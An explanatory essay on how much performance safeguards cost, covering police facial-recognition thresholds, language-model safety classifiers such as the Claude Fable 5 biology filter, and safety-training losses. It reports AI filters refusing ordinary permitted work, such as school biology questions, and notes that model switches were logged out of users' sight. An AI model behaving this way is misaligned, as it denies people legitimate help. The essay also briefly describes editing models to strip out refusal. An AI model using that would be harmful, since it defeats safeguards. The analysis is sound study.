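Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). Police chiefs learned of them that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

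The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that a tactic which had once worked now "returned results of limited benefit". According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,000 fewer would return a possible match. According to the documents, the change had made the results less biased but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

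Police have reasons to value the searches. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study which found that identifications typically took minutes with the searches and around fourteen days without them. The factsheet also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched for his face in footage from the bus and other cameras and arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life. In 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

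This evidence supports using face searches. To support the lower threshold, police would need to show that investigations like the Walters case depended on matches that the higher threshold would have removed. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Fussey added that wrong matches divert police resources, so some of the leads that forces lost may have been wasting their time.

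### How many true leads were lost

The fall from 56% to 14% combines a loss of true matches with a reduction in false ones. Suppose that police ran 1,000 searches at each setting, so that 560 returned a possible match before the change and 140 after it. Both of these invented breakdowns fit:

| | Right person returned, before | Only wrong faces, before | Right person returned, after | Only wrong faces, after | True matches lost |
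|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false matches | 150 | 410 | 138 | 2 | 12 |
| Mostly true matches | 400 | 160 | 138 | 2 | 262 |

If the first row is right, the stricter threshold lost police 12 true matches but spared them 408 searches that offered only wrong faces, so they had little reason to complain. The second row's figures would mean they lost almost two thirds of their true matches, a serious loss of performance.

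The laboratory's figures support the first row. Even at 0.90, the algorithm lost only about 8% of true matches. If the higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90, and police searches lost true matches at the same rate, at most about 152 of the original 560 searches could have returned the right person. Police also search a database about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a stranger with a similar face.

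But the volunteers' pictures were much better than most of those that police have. The faces were in focus, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. A poor picture can lower the score of a true match, so a strict threshold may discard far more true matches in police work than it did in the test. The laboratory cautioned that the threshold might need tuning to the quality of the images. In Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, Scotland's biometrics commissioner warns that many custody photographs in national databases are also not good enough for effective matching. We therefore cannot tell from the laboratory's curve how many true leads police lost.

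Police records could have at least roughly settled it. Forces could have taken past searches in which other evidence later confirmed the match and counted how many of the correct faces scored below the higher threshold. This is the paired comparison of the previous section, and it needs no new searches. The complaint about lost leads would have been weak if 95 of 100 confirmed matches had stayed above the threshold, and strong if only 35 had. Wilding and Boffey report no such count and describe no trial of an intermediate threshold, although the laboratory's curve suggests that one might have removed most of the false matches and kept most of the true ones.

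Based on the public evidence, the police did not meet either part of the test for rejecting a safeguard. They measured a drop in output rather than in correct identifications, and they did not say how many correct identifications their investigations needed.

### The manual checks that police relied on instead

With the lower threshold back in place, human review was the main protection against a false match. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The Home Office notes that these checks existed before the laboratory's findings and says they reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police reissued the training and guidance after the findings.

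Nobody has published an error rate for these checks. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the officers' corrections. The officers' task is harder than comparing two random faces because the algorithm searches millions of photographs for the ones that look most like the suspect, so even a wrong candidate is likely to be a lookalike.

In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published an inspection of how police use these searches. Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate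 action. Inspectors also found that some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings weaken the case for the reversal, because the police kept a setting with more false matches on the understanding that officers would catch them. The findings don't show how often officers missed a false match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, as Wilding and Boffey note, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that inspectors found police do not always log their use of the technology, which makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring.

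CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74%, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for an officer to check, up from 56% in 2024. Forces may be submitting better pictures, the settings may be looser, or the inspectorate may have counted differently, so the rise doesn't mean that searches have become more successful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, over a year after the reversal. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given that the office regularly dealt with the Home Office and the police.

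### The replacement algorithm

Police could also have reduced the bias by changing the algorithm. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose to buy an algorithm from another company, Idemia, and had the laboratory test it on the same volunteers' photographs.

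The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the algorithm returned every true match and no false ones for every demographic group. Idemia's scores use a different scale. On these photographs, police could have removed the false positives without losing any true matches. A better algorithm can thus improve the whole trade-off between safety and performance, whereas changing the threshold only selects a point on it.

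Differences between groups reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold well outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned somebody, but the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm returned 95% of true matches overall, but 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men. Police could therefore bring back some of the unfairness by choosing a bad threshold.

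A perfect score also means that the test was too easy to show the algorithm's limits. If the searches were independent, zero false positives in 3,914 searches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%. But each volunteer supplied about ten pictures, so the searches weren't independent, and counting people instead of pictures raises that limit to about 0.7%. The larger uncertainty is how the algorithm will perform on poor security footage and a national database. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office commits to basing the settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and to monitoring accuracy and fairness in use.

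It is unclear whether police are using the new algorithm yet. The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. The inspection, which was due to begin by the end of March 2026, found continuing bias, which suggests that forces were still using the old algorithm for at least part of the period it covered.

The government now intends to put police use of facial recognition under a new statute with an independent oversight body, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The plan does not specify how police would have to show that a particular use, or a particular setting, is necessary. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how necessity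 and proportionality would be measured and who would judge whether each application works.

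## Filters that screen requests to language models

Chatbot filters also rely on thresholds. Many companies run a classifier alongside the language model that writes the answers. The classifier is a second, usually smaller AI model that scores how likely each conversation is to be harmful. The company can easily count the requests its filter blocks, but somebody has to check them to find out how many were harmless.

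*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built filters against requests for help with chemical weapons. The team first wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that defines permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The team then had a language model write many requests and answers of both kinds, and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier scores the request, and the other scores the answer after each new word or part of a word. If the answer's score passes a set threshold, the system stops writing.

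A filter does not change the model, so a developer can measure how much the filter reduces performance by switching it off and comparing the results. Filters block some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. They also need extra computing and can delay the answer.

### Computing and delay

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. The delay a filter adds depends mostly on how early it can classify the answer. If a model writes 50 words a second, a filter that scores only finished answers would make the user wait ten seconds to see any of a 500-word answer. Scoring the answer as the model writes it lets the first words appear almost at once, but the filter may then cut off a harmless answer while the user is reading it.

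*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the computing by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the requests the probe sends on still get an answer, so a false alarm by the probe uses a little computing but rarely blocks anybody.

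| System | Computing added (older system = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both using classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system's 3.5% is a share of the computing that the older filter added, not of the computing that the language model uses. If the older filter still added 23.7% to the language model's computing, the new one would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the models have changed since 2025.

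The new design tested by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by a system of the older type that they ran for comparison. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold fall but overstates the improvement. The 2025 figure counts conversations, whereas the 2026 figure counts requests, and a filter has ten chances to refuse in a conversation with ten requests.

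The last system, with the probe, refuses about 14 more requests in every 100,000 than the two-stage system without one, but uses roughly an eighth of the computing. It was also the hardest of the four to misuse, so most developers would probably accept the extra refusals.

### Three ways to count blocked requests

The most direct way to measure how many refusals a filter adds is to run it on a sample of real traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested 5,000 conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Since a filter can only add refusals, the formula for paired tests gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.55 points. An early prototype had refused 44% of traffic, which the team reduced partly by describing permitted content in more detail and resetting the thresholds. The range of forbidden topics also matters. When the rules covered biological,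 radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

A company can collect such figures without inconveniencing users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on real traffic for a month and recorded its decisions without acting on them, a practice called shadow deployment. Somebody still has to read the flagged requests to work out the false positive rate, because some of them may really be harmful. The sample may also contain too few conversations from small groups to measure the filter's effect on them. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from a toxicologist, a sample of 5,000 contains about five such conversations.

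Researchers have written sets of harmless requests that look alarming. XSTest, an early set, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench covers a wider range of topics, and its "Hard" subset contains the requests closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful. A few hundred of these questions can be enough to show a difference between two filters, but a filter that blocks 5% of them will block a much smaller share of ordinary traffic.

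Sharma and colleagues used both kinds of evidence to set their thresholds. They looked for the settings that caught the most misuse while raising the false positive rate by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and by no more than five points on OR-Bench. These limits resemble non-inferiority margins. The increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the limits did not protect every subject equally.

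The best way to test a filter for use in a profession is to give it that profession's routine tasks. For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biology software company LatchBio gave 40 legitimate research tasks to six freely available filters. Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of them, Qwen3Guard 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard 11 each. Five of the six filters refused a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella* and a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes. LatchBio suspects that the filters react to the names of diseases rather than to what the researcher is asking. Because the test had only 40 tasks, Llama Guard 4's true refusal rate on such work could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, but even 40% would make it a poor filter for a biology laboratory.

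User complaints are easy to collect but hard to turn into a rate of wrongly blocked requests. In April 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool filed more than 30 reports of such blocks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Most people who meet a block don't report it, so the actual number could be anywhere from about thirty to thirty thousand. The reports are still useful for choosing areas to test, including structural biology, cybersecurity teaching material and requests written in Russian.

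### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to selected organisations. Fable 5 differs in having filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of these filters flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

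The biology filter was much broader than its predecessors. In 2025, the company told TIME that it wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). By 2026, it was no longer sure that a narrow filter was enough. It worried that well-resourced people would seek help with dangerous research, and its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. It therefore diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

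Anthropic explained its reasons more fully that August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Harmful and beneficial biology often involve the same work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. People with bad intentions can also disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore has the filter block a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, which lie between those it considers dual-use (useful for good or harm) and those that are clearly harmless. At launch, that margin covered nearly all of biology. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

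The alternative it describes was to delay the model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise filter. That estimate seems fair, since the revised filter arrived about two months after the launch. Waiting would have kept Fable 5 from everyone, including programmers and accountants who never ask about biology, whereas the broad filter mainly affected people who do. For a general-purpose product, that is a good argument for launching early. Biologists gained much less from the early launch, because they could barely use Fable 5 for their own research either way.

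### Complaints and outside tests

Researchers objected at once. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of disease at a Gates Foundation institute, reported that a conversation switched to the weaker model on the first turn, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer triggered a switch by asking "What is protein?" In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an AI researcher called the biology and cybersecurity filters potentially frustrating but thought the company was within its rights to use them.

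The way Anthropic presented the model probably added to the frustration. Its launch announcement described Mythos 5's work in drug design and molecular biology at some length, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described Fable 5 to the drug industry as a leading tool for drug discovery. A reader could easily have missed that the public version would pass such work to another model.

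*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an independent test, run in June, of how often Fable 5's filter blocks harmless questions. The tester sent Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered them all, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 in virology. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

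The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many of the eight subjects were close to biology. The results for each subject are more useful, even with so few questions. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which would have been very unlikely if it blocked fewer than about 78% of such questions in general. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, similarly reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

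Some users may not have known they had been switched to a different model. Anthropic had promised to tell them, but its programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Users who overlook a switch can't complain about it, which is another reason complaints give too low a count.

### The August revision and the people it helped

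Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June and prepared to restore it once the US had lifted export controls. On 7 August, the company announced a revised biology filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the revised filter diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests.

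The revised filter lets through most everyday questions about health, symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and allows more help for clinicians. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the new filter still catches everything Anthropic considers risky, at least 85% of the earlier diversions were of requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

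An overall rate can stay low while a filter shuts out almost an entire profession. In this invented example, people start 100,000 sessions, and biology is the only reason for a diversion:

| Users | Sessions | Diverted at launch | Diverted after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research biologists | 500 | 475 (95%) | 450 (90%) |
| People with health or school questions | 5,000 | 3,750 (75%) | 200 (4%) |
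| Everyone else | 94,500 | 275 (0.3%) | 25 (0.03%) |
| All | 100,000 | 4,500 (4.5%) | 675 (0.7%) |

At launch, the provider could truthfully report that it diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, although research biologists could hardly use the model for their work. After the revision, it could report 85% fewer diversions, but almost nothing would have changed for the biologists. Breakdowns by group should therefore include professions too.

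### The loss when a weaker model answers

A user whose request the filter refuses outright gets nothing. If another model answers, the user loses only the difference between the two models on that task:

average loss = share of tasks diverted × (stronger model's score − weaker model's score on those tasks)

If the stronger model scores 10 points higher on virology, a virologist who has 95% of tasks diverted loses 9.5 points on average. With the same gap, the average loss across all users is 0.45 points, because 4.5% of all tasks are diverted.

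In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions as a fallback, and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks involved the blocked subjects. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to turn on the fallback, or they get no answer to a blocked request.

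The 38-point difference on GPQA Diamond measures how much performance the fallback recovered, not how much users lost by getting Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Measuring that loss would require running the blocked questions on the unfiltered model, Mythos 5, which outsiders could not access. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

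The gap is probably tiny for a question like "What is protein?" and large for research. When Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, they preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. The difference between easy questions and research matters for judging the August revision, which mostly removed diversions of easy questions. In the invented example, if a research biologist lost 20 points from each diversion and everyone else lost one, the revision would reduce the total loss by only about a third, even though it reduced the number of diversions by 85%.

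The performance lost to a filter can also change while the filter stays the same. By August, diverted biology requests went to a newer model, Opus 5. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of Fable 5's successor, reports scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, so diverting tasks like these may not have reduced performance. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. If the gap in biology is similar, diversion now lowers the score by over 20 points. The two Fable scores may be too low, because the filters were on during the test and Opus 5 answered the biology tasks they caught.

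### What has changed since August

Fable 5.1 kept the revised biology filter, so requests for research and development in the life sciences still go to Opus models, but Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity filter. Users can now ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write programs that exploit them. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session in its programming tool.

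In August, the company announced an 85% reduction in biology-related diversions in general, but in September it applied that figure to diversions of harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The later description fits the revision's purpose, and it gives professional biologists no reason to expect that their own diversions fell by close to 85%.

Anthropic has created an access programme for them in partnership with the US government. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with a filter designed for professional research. The first participants had enrolled by the September announcement, when access was limited to US organisations. Such a programme can reduce the loss without relaxing the filter for the public, because the company decides partly by who is asking, but it does not help researchers who are not yet eligible.

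The restrictions also apply to the later Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, including those about virology, toxicology and drug design, still go to Opus 5. The company doesn't recommend any Fable model for professional biology research.

The help page also describes effects that a count of diversions leaves out. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false alarm can affect every answer that follows. Files, search results and stored memories can set off the filter, as can the user's own words. Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter stops before an answer begins, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It says this discourages coordinated attacks on the filters, and that false positives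 are rarest in the categories where it charges. A scientist with a legitimate request may still pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

### Unequal losses across languages

Safeguards can also reduce performance more for speakers of some languages than for others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) studied this for safety training rather than filters. It compared each of four freely available models with a version edited to remove the tendency to refuse. The removal method finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies refusal, then edits the model so that it can no longer produce that pattern.

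Yoon and colleagues drew 100 harmless but alarming requests from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and had them translated from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Both versions of each model answered, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for the first answer. The study's "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons won by the version without safeguards. On a subset of the requests, with three of the models and two different judges, the results were:

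| Language | Safety Cost, GPT-5-mini as judge | Safety Cost, GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Chinese | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| Thai | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Korean | 44.3% | 41.8% |

A cost of 50% would mean the judge had no overall preference between the two versions. On these figures, it usually preferred the safety-trained version in all four languages, but by a smaller margin in Korean and Thai than in English. In most models, the cost was higher in most other languages than in English, and the training also gave many of them less protection.

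On OR-Bench-Hard, differences in refusals explained most of the pattern. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models refused only slightly more often, and much of the loss came from answers that were less practical or covered less, which counting refusals alone would miss.

Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked some of the judge's decisions. When neither side called a tie, the speakers and the judge chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the editing had simply damaged some languages more than others, and found little sign of it on ordinary tasks.

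The pattern does not hold for every model. Qwen3 lost less performance in several languages than in English, apparently because the safety training often failed to take effect in those languages, which also left their speakers with more harmful answers. The researchers then trained two small Qwen3 models that were identical except that one received safety examples in English. The performance loss was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This agrees with the result for the larger Qwen3 model, which supports the editing method, but it also means that the study's only direct comparison of training with and without safety examples found the greatest loss in English. How a developer trains a model probably determines which speakers lose the most performance.

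The complaints about Russian requests suggest that a filter could be just as uneven across languages, but testing it is simpler. The developer translates the same harmless requests into each language and counts how many the filter blocks. A filter doesn't alter the answers it lets through, so the developer needs to compare answer quality only for requests that go to another model.

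## Safety training and other changes to the model itself

Safety training, unlike a filter, can change any answer a model gives. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and it uses many of the same weights to refuse a request for a poison and to solve an equation. Training adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to reproduce the training examples. If those examples are all refusals, nothing in the process preserves the model's ability to solve equations. The model also picks up habits unrelated to safety. If it is trained on a thousand refusals, each after one line of reasoning, it may start to answer mathematics questions after one line too.

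Researchers call the capability lost in this way the alignment tax, or safety tax.

### What to compare the trained model with

Most studies measure the performance lost to safety training by testing a model before and after it. That comparison includes every effect of the extra training, whether or not the safety objective caused it. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same data and with the same amount of compute, but without the safety objective.

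Suppose the provider of the triage tool retrains it on 50,000 new photographs and, as a safeguard, makes the training penalise a missed melanoma ten times as heavily as before. The original tool correctly cleared 80% of harmless lesions, and the retrained one clears 81%. Retraining on the same photographs with the old penalties would have produced a tool that clears 84%, so the heavier penalty lowers the rate by three percentage points. Comparing the retrained tool with the original doesn't reveal this loss, because the improvement from the new photographs more than offsets it.

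A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the safeguard's effect. If the new photographs were badly labelled, retraining might have lowered the figure to 76% with the old penalties and 75% with the heavier one. The comparison would show a five-point drop, but the safeguard would have caused only one point of it, and better labels might recover the other four.

A matched model requires a second training run. That is affordable for a short round of safety training, but it doubles the cost of training if the safeguard applies to all of a model's training.

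### From the first measurements to the "safety tax"

The idea of an alignment tax dates from at least 2021, when Askell and colleagues discussed it in a paper on language assistants. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) recounts that the study found "minimal regressions" on standard language tasks. Also in 2022, Anthropic reported that its models with fewer than about 10 billion weights lost capability, while larger ones gained.

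In 2024, Lin and colleagues measured the losses more systematically. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models, for example by averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, was the best remedy they tested.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, lost much more performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a freely available reasoning model, separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and safe responses. The responses in DirectRefusal all give the same short piece of reasoning and then refuse, while those in SafeChain work through each request at length. The tests were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems),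 GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and 1,000 harmful requests.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

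DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at all three subjects than it had been before its reasoning training. The average fell by 30.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 39 if we treat the versions as having answered separate questions. The 7.1-point fall with SafeChain is much less certain, with an interval of −1.6 to 15.8, mainly because AIME24 is so short that three problems account for ten points.

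The result also varied between models. With SafeChain, another reasoning model, DeepSeek32B, answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so SafeChain was a bad safeguard for that model however much performance its purpose required.

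Huang and colleagues compared each model with itself before safety training, so their figures include any harm from training on 1,000 short or unfamiliar examples, whether or not those examples concern safety. They suspected that this affected the results. DeepSeek32B may have lost so little performance because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers.

### Training methods that lose less

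Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and refusals in the safety data in its own words, and trained it on the rewritten version. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten data lowered it only to 48.7%. After training on the rewritten data, the model responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% after training on the original data.

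Rewriting the examples removed about three quarters of the loss while giving up little safety. Most of the damage seems to have come from how the examples were written, so a developer who rejected safety training after measuring the 39-point loss would have been judging it by a flawed version. Rewriting helped much less on STAR-1, another set of safety data, where it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

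The amount of training data also matters. Ten harmful examples from STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2%, almost as much as 1,000 examples did. But the model trained on those ten refused about 70% of the harmless requests in XSTest, whereas the original model refused none, apparently because ten harmful examples teach a model to refuse but not which requests to refuse.

Xie and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, without changing the original weights. With an adapter trained on the rewritten data, the model responded safely to 98.7% of harmful requests and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the original model. An adapter trained on the unrewritten data didn't reduce performance either, but its safety scores were identical to the original model's, so the training probably had almost no effect.

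A more elaborate method comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. Their training mixes harmful requests with mathematics, coding and general questions. At each step, the method calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two changes partly oppose each other, it removes the opposing part from the safety change:

adjusted safety change = *s* − (*s*·*r* / *r*·*r*) *r*, whenever *s*·*r* is negative

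Here *s* and *r* are the two changes, written as lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If *s* = (−3, 4) and *r* = (1, 0), the adjusted change is (0, 4), which keeps the part of the safety change that doesn't harm reasoning. The guarantee is approximate, because a step of any practical size can still do some harm to reasoning.

On a 7-billion-weight model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights scored slightly higher than before. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model with 671 billion weights, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

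Sun and colleagues conclude that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. Their theory defines the loss at each step relative to training on reasoning data alone, which is a like-for-like comparison. Their results instead compare the finished models with the originals, which had not had the extra training in mathematics and coding. A model given only that training might have scored higher. Removing the adjustment from the method lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by about 12 problems in 500 on a mathematics test and two in 166 on a coding test, and chance could explain both drops.

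Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On three sets of harmless questions that sound alarming, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when the training included harmless examples. An average of exam scores does not measure these refusals.

### Whether safety training can improve performance

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from 2024, argues that the best safety methods make models more capable rather than less. Its main example is RLHF, which makes models less toxic and which all the leading companies adopted because customers preferred the results. The essay points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than the same model before RLHF. It also argues that OpenAI's o1 models reason better and resist misuse more strongly because their training rewarded each step of their reasoning.

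The essay is right that a developer can't assume that safety training reduces performance. But its comparison of GPT-4 with the version without RLHF counts everything RLHF taught as a benefit of safety, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A commenter on the essay objected that the model would probably have become at least as capable, and perhaps more so, if raters had rewarded only helpfulness. The authors replied that RLHF changes much more than what a model refuses. That is true, but it makes a comparison with a model trained only for helpfulness more necessary, because a developer could keep those other changes without the safety objective.

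There is little direct evidence. Yoon and colleagues trained a matched pair of small models, one with safety examples and one without. The judge preferred the one with safety examples on average across four languages, though not in English. Safety training can therefore improve some answers, but one pair of small models is a narrow basis for a general rule.

A method can also raise capability and still leave safe systems at a disadvantage. Suppose a technique adds ten points to any model's score, and making the model safe then takes away four. The safe model scores six points higher than the old one, but a competitor who uses the technique without the safety step scores four points higher than the safe model.

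### Young's geometric definition

Young proposes a mathematical definition of the alignment tax. As a model reads a request, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the point that way makes the model's behaviour safer. Each capability, such as arithmetic, has a direction too. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection, or shadow, on the space that the capability directions span:

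τ = ‖P_C v‖²

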